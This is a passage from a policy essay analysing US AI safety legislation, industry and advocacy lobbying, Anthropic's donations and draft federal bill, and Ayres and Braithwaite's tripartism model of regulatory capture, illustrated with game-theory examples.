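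Advocates therefore obtained the first state law of its kind, but without the audits or the power to block a dangerous release. Developers accepted less burdensome duties, since the largest developers already published safety plans.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It was stricter than California's SB 53 because it prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. Safety groups and parents' organizations supported it, while technology trade groups and investors urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or rewrite it.

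In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later pass agreed changes. Hochul reached such an agreement with the sponsors in December 2025 after months of private negotiation, and the new text borrowed heavily from SB 53.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
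| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million | $10 million, $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

The industry got the release ban removed and the maximum penalties cut by 90 percent. Advocates kept the shorter reporting deadline and gained an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. A $1 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, so the law's effect will depend largely on publicity and on how active that office is. The law takes effect in January 2027.

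### The attempt to override state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate, with support from large technology companies and investors. State attorneys general from both parties, Republican governors, child-safety groups, musicians and AI safety organizations opposed it. Negotiators tried shortening the ban and adding exceptions, but the compromise failed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

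Supporters tried again that autumn to include the measure in the annual defense bill, but congressional leaders left it out. President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. Because an executive order cannot repeal state laws, he used it to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to threaten some states' broadband funding. Bills to establish a national framework and suspend state AI laws were still before Congress in 2026. Cruz and Representative Jay Obernolte were among the main supporters of preemption.

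The industry argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage, Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. Leading the Future's directors, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, also present rapid development as crucial for the economy, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Even without the argument about China, there is a good case for a single national standard. A developer cannot sensibly train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state in effect makes rules for people who never voted for its legislators. A small company may struggle to track dozens of laws that a large one can assign to its legal department. The federal government also has the classified information needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

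Safety groups reply that the proposals would have removed state rules without replacing them with an adequate federal rule. States can also act sooner than Congress and try different approaches. The conflict between states' frontier safety rules was modest by the end of 2025, because New York had copied much of California's text. The patchwork argument was more convincing for the hundreds of other state AI bills, on matters such as hiring and chatbots. A federal law could resolve most of the dispute by setting strong national duties and overriding only state laws that cover the same issues. Both sides can support such a law in principle, so they mainly disagree about how strict it should be.

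Neither side has won in Congress, partly because each needs Congress to change existing policy. Advocates of a federal testing rule need a new law. Once states have passed their own laws, companies that want to preempt them also need a new federal law, and they face the same obstacles that make a federal safety rule hard to pass. Safety groups can also try in many state capitals, and they need to win in only a few large states. The industry needs just one victory in Congress, which gives it good reason to spend so much on congressional elections.

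### Votes on data centers

On the day of the midterms, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, the buildings whose computers train and run AI models. The measures would restrict construction, and their supporters cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. By CNBC's count, voters sided against the industry on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

Opposition to AI data centers was broader than any safety group's membership. In a Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), 70 percent of Americans opposed building one in their area.

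Voting takes little effort, which suits a large group. Residents also had more at stake than the citizen in the hypothetical testing example, because a nearby data center may affect their water, electricity bills and home values. They didn't have to persuade a committee chair or a governor either, and an industry that can stop a bill with one veto has no similar advantage in a referendum.

This lesson is harder to apply to safety rules. None of these measures required anyone to test a model, and a voter who rejects a data center because of its noise may have no opinion about biological weapons. Local organizers also chose where to fight, and they probably tended to choose places where people were already angry. Still, the results give legislators evidence of public hostility to AI companies that no advocacy group could buy.

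### How the outcomes fit the models

Olson's theory fits the lobbying figures well. Companies hired most of the lobbyists, while safety groups depended on a few foundations and rich individuals. But once those donors had paid to organize the cause, safety advocates could compete in some contests, including the Bores race.

Becker's model helps explain why the surviving rules are mild, since Wiener succeeded with a bill that cost developers much less than his first. The menu auction model and Peltzman's model of a vote-seeking official also predict a compromise. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what each side offered Newsom and Hochul and what the governors would have done without the offers. Culpepper's argument about quiet politics fits this contest, in which the industry gained a great deal in Hochul's private negotiation but lost the public fight over preemption by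 98 votes.

Each outcome has other plausible explanations. Newsom may have sincerely thought that SB 1047 regulated the wrong models. Hochul announced her agreement about a week after Trump's executive order, when a milder law that matched California's may have seemed easier to defend. Senators from both parties disliked the moratorium partly because it would have interfered with state laws on child safety and musicians' voices, which had little to do with frontier models.

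There are more election results, but still too few to test reliably whether AI money helps candidates win. Suppose the money raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, a large effect. Even if the money were randomly assigned to half of a set of evenly matched races, a researcher would need nearly 800 races in total for an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect. In 2026 the AI super PACs spent in 68 races, which they chose themselves, and many of those seats were safe.

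## When regulated firms fund or join the safety side

Some of the money for AI safety advocacy comes from a company that the proposed rules would bind. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to the nonprofit behind the Public First super PACs. Support like this could help advocates pass rules that they could not pass alone, but it could also lead them to ask only for rules that suit the company.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

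The economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this kind of alliance using laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby for such laws on principle. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, want them too because they have no legal competition that day, and the two groups never have to meet. Yandle expected these alliances to do best when the public was already worried about something and the remedy happened to move money toward an organized group.

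Yandle called the theory crude in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. One difficulty is that almost every rule benefits somebody, so a firm's profit from a rule is not evidence that the firm caused it. The theory is more useful for examining a rule's details. If a firm with money at stake helped shape a rule, the rule should contain features that serve the firm and do little for the stated purpose.

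### How a costly rule can raise a firm's profits

Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the bootlegger's profit more exactly in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can gain from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure hurts its competitors more, because it can then charge more or take their customers. For a firm that sells the same quantity q as before,

change in profit = q × (Δp − Δa)

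where Δp is the rise in the market price and Δa is the rise in the firm's own average cost. The firm profits whenever the price rises by more than its own cost per unit.

Suppose a testing rule costs every developer $40 million a year, whatever its size. A large developer with 40 million subscribers pays $1 per subscriber, and a small one with 2 million pays $20. The small developer was earning $15 per subscriber, or $30 million a year, so under the rule it would lose $10 million a year, and it closes. If 1.5 million of its customers move to the large developer, which earns $30 a year on each, the large developer gains $45 million and is $5 million ahead after the cost of testing. With less competition it may also be able to raise its price, and another 50 cents per subscriber would bring in about $21 million more.

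The result depends on whom the rule covers and what the large developer was already doing. These figures leave prices unchanged:

| Rule | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Covers both | Closes | Gains $5 million |
| Covers both, and the large developer already runs the tests | Closes | Gains $45 million |
| Exempts the small developer | Unaffected | Loses $40 million |

The second row also has an innocent interpretation. A company that wants to test its models carefully may fear losing business to rivals that don't, and a rule that binds everyone removes that fear. Sincere and cynical companies would both support the rule, so an observer can't tell them apart by their support alone.

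### High-sulfur coal

The best-documented alliance of this kind concerns coal-fired power plants. Under a 1971 federal standard, a new plant could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel. Many plants could meet it cheaply by burning low-sulfur coal from the western states. This competition threatened mines in the East and Midwest, whose coal contained more sulfur.

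In 1977 Congress changed the law so that new plants also had to remove a percentage of the sulfur, however clean their coal was. In practice this meant installing scrubbers, which gave plants less reason to pay for cleaner western coal. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler traced the change to an alliance between environmental groups and eastern coal interests, including the miners' union. They argued that the requirement cost billions of dollars more than necessary and could make the air dirtier in some places, partly because expensive new plants encouraged utilities to keep old ones running.

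Many of the environmentalists had their own reason to want more than a limit that utilities could meet with western coal alone, because such a limit did less to protect the clean air of the West. The coal producers could get what they needed without stopping the regulation of sulfur, by influencing how the law required plants to reduce it, a detail that few members of the public would notice.

### Whether safety rules protect the largest developers

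Opponents of AI regulation often make a similar charge. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called equating regulation with capture "an overly simplified picture of the world," noting that many people see regulation as a limit on corporate power.

The usual reply to the charge is that safety laws exempt small firms. California's SB 53, for instance, puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the example above, an exemption turns the large developer's gain into a $40 million loss. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which suggests they did not expect it to protect them.

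An exemption can still discourage growth. If the small developer has to start paying $40 million once it crosses the threshold, it needs about 2.7 million new subscribers, more than it has now, to make crossing worthwhile. This matters less at the frontier, where $40 million would add only 4 percent to the costs of a company that spends $1 billion on a model.

Rules can also favor some firms for reasons other than size. A company that runs its models on its own computers can easily meet a requirement to be able to shut down every copy of a model, but a company that lets anyone download its models cannot. Anthropic (2026) also supports tighter export controls on advanced chips and measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's. Both would burden competitors, especially Chinese ones, much more than Anthropic. There are also serious security arguments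 for both policies, so the Baptist and the bootlegger each have reason to support them.

A slowdown is harder to classify. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers pace the most advanced work, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A pause that kept every company at its current level would preserve Anthropic's lead, but a waiting period for only the most capable models would hold back the leader first and let the others catch up.

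### Anthropic's donations

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In February, it said that AI companies have a responsibility to make the technology serve the public good and not just their own interests. By July, it was arguing that models were improving so fast that transparency rules were no longer enough, and that governments needed a way to slow or block a dangerous release.

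Neither gift may be used to influence any candidate's election. Transformer first reported this in April, in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Until then most of the press had assumed the opposite, including Bloomberg Government in *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the condition after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law barring government contractors from making political contributions, so the condition may reflect legal caution as much as restraint.

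The mistaken impression probably helped Public First. Transformer argued that Anthropic's apparent backing made the group look like a credible rival to Leading the Future and may have attracted other donors. It also said the group could turn out to be a "paper tiger" without election money. That prediction now looks wrong, since Public First's network later outspent Leading the Future in the Bores primary.

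Restricted money can also help a campaign indirectly. On the usual reading of the tax rules, a nonprofit like Public First Action must keep election work below about half of its spending. Every dollar Anthropic pays for public education therefore lets the group spend almost another dollar from other donors on elections. The distinction between public education and election work is also unclear. One of the group's advertisements said New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards, without telling them how to vote.

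Executives may give their own money without such conditions. In May, Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which could spend it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

Anthropic had supplied about a quarter of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised by the end of June. Axios reported that none of June's surge in donations came from the company. The July gift would have raised Anthropic's share to at most 40 percent. These sums are small for Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center, which counts the company among the "Big AI" donors it says drown out ordinary voters, puts Anthropic's value at close to $1 trillion. An increase of one part in 25,000 in that value would repay both gifts, so we can't tell from their size whether the company expects to profit from them.

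### The draft federal bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Many safety advocates thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July.

Under the draft bill described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or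 a model escaping its developer's control.

The critics' first main objection was that Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them and license them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) predicted that evaluators would compete under the draft to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The second main objection concerned the court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that judges would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell judges to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

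Both bills would override state laws on frontier safety. Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. It would give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. But Hashim found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape control, and the risks of automated AI research.

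The FRONTIER Act also fell short of what advocates wanted. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would have restricted state rules for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) judged that draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but worse than no law because it would override so much state law.

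Anthropic's timing fits a pattern described by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), in which Congress is most likely to regulate when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than a single federal rule. By October 2026, Illinois had joined California and New York in passing a frontier AI law, and Hashim expected stronger state laws soon. A developer facing these laws has a commercial reason to want a federal law early.

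### How Anthropic responded

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces most of Cimino's reply. Cimino said that a few congressional offices had asked to see the company's policy framework as legislation, that the damage thresholds came from California law, and that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. He compared the court procedure to emergency orders on workplace safety. Mowshowitz answered that a judge can issue such an order without notice to the employer, and that the response to a dangerous AI model needs to be at least as fast.

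凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report, reproduces in full a longer defense that Amodei posted in December. He took responsibility for two mistakes: presenting the legislative text in a form that looked like a complete bill, and overriding too much state law. He wrote that he had not read it himself because the company was not making a serious push to pass it. He said Anthropic would now support mandatory testing and audits, employee-level access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow AI self-improvement, and power to block releases on safety grounds. He argued that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

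Amodei still defended court review. In his view, an agency that can block any model it likes doesn't have to develop a rigorous procedure and may end up approving more models, while one that must justify its decisions to a judge works more carefully. This is a reasonable argument about agencies in general. It does not explain why the draft told judges to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Anthropic also has a particular reason to fear arbitrary power because the government had already blocked one of its models, Fable 5, in what Mowshowitz calls an ad hoc way. That experience may have taught the company something true about bad procedure, but it also gives Anthropic an interest in making any blocking difficult.

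### What advocates gain and what they may give up

Developer money can make up for the public's failure to organize. A developer that joins the safety side also brings technical knowledge and makes it harder for opponents to argue that nobody in the industry could accept the rules. Amodei claims that a bill like SB 1047 would almost certainly be vetoed unless at least one large developer was neutral or supportive. If he is right, the industry limits what advocates can achieve whether or not they accept its money.

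The danger is that the coalition will ask for no more than the company wants. This can happen without orders from the donor, since a group may drop a demand before anyone objects to it. Legislators may also treat a proposal from the most safety-minded developer as the strictest that anyone could reasonably want. Mowshowitz worried that the draft bill would have this effect.

Safety advocates may do better by taking a developer's money even if they have to ask for a weaker rule in return. In the earlier example of the testing rule, the full test was worth $200 million to the public and the lighter one $150 million. Advocates who had organized a tenth of the public's stake had a one-in-seven chance of passing the full test, for an expected public benefit of about $29 million. Suppose a developer will fund them only if they ask for the lighter test. Accepting is better for the public if the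 money gives the lighter test more than about a 19 percent chance of passing, since 19 percent of $150 million is also about $29 million. The calculation changes if the lighter test comes with a ban on stricter state rules, because advocates then lose the chance to ask for more later.

The best evidence of independence would be a funded group taking a position that hurts its donor's interests. The reaction to the draft bill is only partly such a test, because Encode, one of the bill's harshest critics, takes no corporate money and so had none to lose by objecting. Still, Anthropic made a real change to its stated position after Encode and others criticized the bill, which suggests that a donor can't simply set the terms for a movement that includes groups it doesn't fund. The pressure worked on a company that values its reputation for safety, and might not work on another.

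An objection from Public First would be more informative. The two bills differ on points where Anthropic's interests are easy to identify, such as licenses for evaluators and the burden of proof for blocking a model. If Public First campaigned for the stricter provisions while Anthropic resisted them, the money would appear not to have influenced its judgment. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the money had influenced it, because donors choose groups that already share their views. It would help to compare Public First's requests before and after the gifts, and to compare them with those of similar groups that have no developer funding.

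Anthropic's conduct offers another test. Amodei acknowledges that the company is not free of bias but asks critics not to dismiss its views because of it. Anthropic has now named measures that would delay its own releases. If a bill containing them comes close to passing, the company can lobby for it despite the delays or justify supporting a milder one.

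## Tripartism, a formal role for advocacy groups in regulation

An advocacy group that depends on donors can lobby and publish, but it rarely takes part when a regulator and a company settle what the company must do. Law professor Ian Ayres and sociologist John Braithwaite proposed including such groups in these negotiations, first in the article *Tripartism* (1991) and then in *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

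Tripartism would give a public-interest group, meaning one that claims to act for a diffuse interest such as safety, three legal powers. The group and all its members could see whatever the regulator sees. The group could take part in the regulator's negotiations with a firm. It could also sue or prosecute a violator on the same terms as the regulator.

In a unionized factory, for example, an elected safety representative would accompany the government inspector, attend the closing meeting and receive the report. If the inspector failed to act on a serious violation, the representative could take the case to court. Most Australian states had moved toward such a system by the time the book appeared. Ayres and Braithwaite expected groups to sue rarely, because a lawsuit costs more than a negotiation and usually achieves less. But they thought nobody would take a group seriously in negotiations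 unless it could sue.

The proposal covers enforcement of existing rules. Ayres and Braithwaite thought a single group would be too narrow a basis for writing new ones.

### Why trust and capture grow together

A regulator who knows a firm well can work with it to solve problems cheaply, but is also easier to capture. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky studied 96 Australian regulatory agencies and found that they tended to be more cooperative and to prosecute less when they oversaw a few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept returning to the same companies, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. Under these conditions each side expects to deal with the other again, which makes cooperation worthwhile but also lets a corrupt inspector collect a bribe every year.

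The usual remedies are to rotate inspectors and leave them little discretion. But an inspector who is new to a firm and bound by the rules cannot accept a cheaper and cleaner process that the rules don't cover. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted inspectors to stay with the firms they knew and keep wide discretion, while a third party watched how they used it.

### The game between a firm and an agency

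Ayres and Braithwaite built on a model by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a firm and an agency play a prisoner's dilemma over a pollution rule. The firm can cooperate with the purpose of the rule or evade it. The agency can cooperate by overlooking technical violations, or it can insist on the letter of the rule. In Scholz's example, if both cooperate, the firm removes 100 tons of sulfur for $2 million, using a process of its own design. If neither does, the firm removes only 75 tons and spends $3 million.

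The table gives invented payoffs with the same structure, in millions of dollars a year. The agency's payoff is the value of cleaner air to the public.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | Firm 8, agency 8 | Firm 0, agency 10 |
| Firm evades | Firm 10, agency 0 | Firm 6, agency 6 |

Let T be the payoff from exploiting a cooperative opponent (10), R the payoff when both cooperate (8), P the payoff when neither does (6), and S the payoff to the side that the other exploits (0). The game is a prisoner's dilemma because

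T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S

If the two sides meet only once, each does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. They end up with 6 each, although they would have had 8 each if both had cooperated.

Repeated meetings can fix this. Suppose each side plays tit for tat, which means that it cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move. Let δ be the value today of a dollar expected next year. It is lower for a player who is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last. The political scientist Robert Axelrod showed that tit for tat can sustain cooperation if

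δ > (T − R) / (T − P) and δ > (T − R) / (R − S)

With the payoffs above, these limits are 0.5 and 0.25, so cooperation lasts if both sides value next year's dollar at more than 50 cents. A firm that starts evading gains $2 million in the first year and then loses $2 million each year the mistrust continues.

### How much capture is too much

Capture enters the model as a change in what the agency wants. Instead of the public's payoff, a captured agency maximizes

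(1 − α) × public's payoff + α × firm's payoff

where α is 0 if the firm has no hold on the agency and 1 if the agency wants whatever the firm wants. The firm raises α by lobbying, by befriending officials or by paying bribes.

The agency gets 10α from being flexible toward an evading firm and 6 from being strict, so it stops punishing evasion once α exceeds 0.6. In general, this threshold is (P − S) / (T − S).

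A higher α also makes the agency less willing to exploit a cooperative firm, for instance by demanding an expensive scrubber after the firm has cleaned up in another way. Exploitation is worth 10 × (1 − α) to the agency and flexibility is worth 8, so the agency prefers flexibility once α exceeds 0.2, or in general (T − R) / (T − S).

Some capture is therefore useful. Suppose the firm and the agency start out mistrusting each other, with payoffs of 6 each. An agency with an α between 0.2 and 0.6 will treat a cooperative firm fairly and still punish an evasive one. The firm then does best by cooperating, which raises both payoffs to 8. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture, though in ordinary language the regulator is taking the firm's costs seriously.

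Above 0.6, the firm can evade the rule without punishment. If the two sides had been cooperating, evasion brings the firm another $2 million and costs the public $8 million. If they had mistrusted each other, the firm gains $4 million and the public loses $6 million.

Different payoffs can reverse the order of the two limits. If P − S is smaller than T − R, the agency starts tolerating evasion before it stops exploiting honest firms. A firm that lobbies enough to win fair treatment can then also evade the rule safely, and will prefer to.

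### What a third party changes

Now suppose that one or more public-interest groups can prosecute. Each initially wants what an uncaptured agency wants, and any of them can impose strict enforcement by going to court. The firm can therefore evade regulation without being punished only if it captures the agency and every group.

Suppose also that raising α by 0.1 costs the firm $200,000 a year for the agency and another $200,000 for each group. Tolerance of evasion then costs $1.2 million a year per body the firm must win over, and fair treatment costs $400,000 per body. The table shows the firm's net gain, in millions of dollars a year, if the two sides start out mistrusting each other.

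| Groups able to prosecute | Net gain from buying tolerance of evasion | Net gain from buying fair treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −2.0 | 0 |

With one group or none, the firm pays to have its evasion tolerated. With two or three, it does better to comply and seek fair treatment. With four, fair treatment costs more than it is worth, because the firm has to persuade every group not to sue an honest company, and the mistrust continues. Adding groups prevents harmful capture but eventually prevents useful capture too. If the two sides already cooperate, one group is enough to protect the public, because the firm would have to spend $2.4 million on lobbying to gain $2 million from evasion.

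Ayres and Braithwaite saw this difficulty and sought a remedy outside the model's payoffs. They hoped that regulators, firms and advocacy groups that met regularly would come to disapprove both of officials who tolerate cheating and of groups that attack a cooperative firm. That is plausible among people who value each other's respect, but the model has no mechanism that would produce such a culture.

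The model also leaves out common motives. Some inspectors go easy on a firm because they dislike conflict, a form of capture that requires no lobbying. An advocacy group would still help, because leniency would then bring the inspector into conflict with the group. Not all firms look for chances to cheat, either. In a survey of 358 directors of nursing at Australian nursing homes, 42 percent said the owner's attitude was that the home must meet government standards whatever the cost.

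### Competition for the group's seat

A firm might also capture the advocacy group. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite relied on contestability, an idea from the economics of monopoly, rather than on a second watchdog, which a firm could capture too. The only airline on a route may keep fares low if high fares would quickly attract a rival. Similarly, a group that holds the only seat may stay honest if another group could take its place.

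Groups would compete for the seat, and people within each group would compete to represent it. If a firm bribed the representative, members could elect someone else or leave and start a new group. The firm would then have to bribe each new representative.

A group can also influence negotiations it does not attend. In the early 1980s, the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations took seats on only about 50 committees that wrote technical standards. It asked for the drafts and minutes of many others, so their members knew it could still join.

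Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that few real markets fit this theory and that studies of US airline routes contradicted it. A seat may be harder to contest than an air route, because Olson's free-rider problem affects the challengers too. All members gain when a bad representative is replaced, but someone has to read the minutes and organize the challenge. Ayres and Braithwaite think a few attentive people would be enough. Few members of the consumer federation read its representatives' reports, but those who did sometimes forced a representative out. A challenger for a seat also has more to gain than the founder of an ordinary lobby, since the seat comes with legal powers and perhaps public money.

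Challengers need to know what the representative agreed to, which is one reason the proposal gives information to every member of the group. But a competitor's employee could join the group to read a firm's trade secrets. Restricting the information to a few trusted representatives would protect the secrets but make it harder for members to notice that a representative had betrayed the group.

### Who picks the group, and whom it represents

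In the simplest version of the proposal, the government or a council of advocacy groups picks the group. A government that dislikes a rule could pick a timid group to enforce it. *Tripartism* describes two alternatives in a note. Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers suggested that political parties say in their election platforms which groups they would empower and on what terms. Philippe Schmitter proposed vouchers that citizens could give to the groups they wanted the state to fund. The government could then empower the group that received the most vouchers. This would take the choice away from ministers, but it would favor famous groups over technically competent ones.

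The group can be self-interested. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental companies might be good guardians of a law on the quality of new cars, and flour millers of a law against high wheat prices. These businesses know the product and have money to spend on the dispute. But their interests only partly match the public's, since millers want cheap wheat but have little reason to care about the price of bread.

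Insurers often complain about consumer advocates on similar grounds. PropertyCasualty360's *A Seat at the Table* (2010), an opinion piece in the trade press, asked who sets the advocates' agenda when nobody elected them. Seifter (2019), in *Second-Order Participation in Administrative Law*, observes that US law values public participation in agency decisions, but that interest groups do most of the participating and the law almost entirely ignores how this affects the value of participation.

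Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the state should deny these powers to undemocratic groups and withdraw them from groups that lose popular support. This works well for a union, whose members can vote out an officer. It is harder to apply to a group that protects people who do not know they are at risk, because those people have no reason to join.

### Whether the group would ask for too much

A group with the power to prosecute might attack firms that are doing their best, because conflict attracts members and donations and some activists enjoy it. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that exclusion causes much of this zeal. A group that cannot see a firm's records cannot tell whether the firm is cooperating. If it puts the chance of cooperation at 70 percent, then with the payoffs above, strict enforcement is worth 8.8 to the group on average and flexibility only 5.6. Strict enforcement is also the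 better choice at any other probability. A group with the regulator's information could reserve its lawsuits for firms that cheat.

They also argue that a group that demands more than the law requires can bring the result closer to the law. Suppose a rule requires a firm to remove 100 tons of pollution. The firm offers 80, the agency asks for 100, and they settle on 90. If a group that demands 110 joins and the three split their differences evenly, the result is about 97 tons. The group would have to demand 150 tons to bring the result to 110, as far above the requirement as the original settlement was below it. This reasoning assumes that the firm had been removing less than the law required. If the agency already enforced the full 100 tons, an aggressive group could push the result above what the legislature had approved.

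The book received mixed reviews. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a 1993 review, objected that Ayres and Braithwaite did not take the subtle and varied influence of interest groups seriously enough, and concluded that their recommendations were unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. The objection applies most strongly to the assumption that each group starts out wanting what the public wants. A group may care more about its funders or political allies, and a firm would not need to bribe a group whose interests happened to match its own.

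The book anticipates part of this criticism. It discusses union leaders who put a political party ahead of their members, and suggests publicizing the results of negotiations so that members can judge their leaders. This remedy depends on members paying attention, so it is no stronger than the argument for contestability.

Braithwaite has kept to the main claim. In *Relational republican regulation* (2013), he accepted several points from later critics but insisted that regulation should aim openly at reducing domination, meaning the power of some people to control others. On his website, he goes further than the book did, stating that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party takes part. That claim is too strong, given how limited industry influence was in the agencies that Carpenter and Moss's contributors examined.

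### Who pays for it

Legal powers are of little use to a group without lawyers or technical staff. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted governments to pay for such staff, and there was some precedent. By 1979, several US statutes funded interest groups to take part in agency proceedings, according to the magazine *Regulation* (1979).

Public funding removes the free-rider problem because taxpayers cannot opt out of paying. It also gives politicians a way to punish a group that embarrasses them. A legislature could reduce this danger by fixing the budget for several years in advance, but a later legislature could still change it. Private donors can fund a group while a hostile government is in power, but the group then depends on them, as the last section described. A group with several sources of money would be freest to offend any one of them.

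### The powers that comparable schemes granted

No government has adopted the whole proposal across its economy, but several schemes gave outside groups some of the same powers.

| Scheme | Regulator's information | Seat in negotiations | Power to act against violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| US utility consumer advocates | Yes, in rate cases | Yes | Can appeal the regulator's decisions in court |
| Consumer representatives at the US insurance regulators' association | Limited | Can speak at meetings but not vote | No |
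| Worker representatives under US federal safety law | Can accompany inspectors | Partial | Can demand an inspection but not prosecute |
| Worker safety representatives in most Australian states, around 1990 | Yes | Yes | Broadly yes, with variations |
| Residents' councils in nursing homes, as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finance Watch in the European Union | No | No | No |

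### Utility consumer advocates

The best evidence comes from US electricity regulation. Since the early 1970s, 33 states have created public offices to represent consumers before the commissions that set utilities' prices. In 2009, a typical office had 10 to 15 employees and a budget of $1 million to $2 million. Such an office receives the evidence the utility files, can call its own witnesses, and sometimes negotiates a settlement directly with the utility.

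Commissioners cannot simply ignore an advocate, because they must base their decisions on the evidence and a court may overturn an arbitrary decision. In 2006, the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison asked for an 11 percent return on its shareholders' investment. The state's Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who argued for a much lower figure. The commission allowed 10.045 percent, below even the 10.19 percent its own staff had recommended.

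Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector*, examined 1,349 rate reviews of 186 utilities between 1980 and 2007. They compared states with and without consumer advocates, and controlled for lasting differences between states.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of having an advocate |
|---|---|
| Return that the commission allows on shareholders' investment | 0.45 percentage points lower |
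| Average utility's operating income | $7.9 million a year lower, or 3.7 percent |
| Average household's bill, from the lower return | $6.12 a year lower |
| Average household's bill, from the shift in rates between households and businesses | $42 a year lower |
| Chance that a rate review takes place in a given year | 14 percentage points lower |

The reduction in one average utility's income is several times the advocate's entire budget. The drop in rate reviews suggests that utilities also ask for increases less often when they expect organized opposition. A household would not hire a lawyer over several dollars a year, so a public office seems to have overcome the problem Olson described.

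Most of the households' gain, however, is the $42, which reflects a shift in costs to commercial and industrial customers, some of whom presumably pass it on in their prices. That estimate is also uncertain, because only three states created an advocate during the years it covers. The $6.12 comes from shareholders, and its benefit to society depends on whether their earlier returns were too generous. If those returns were already fair, lower ones could discourage useful investment.

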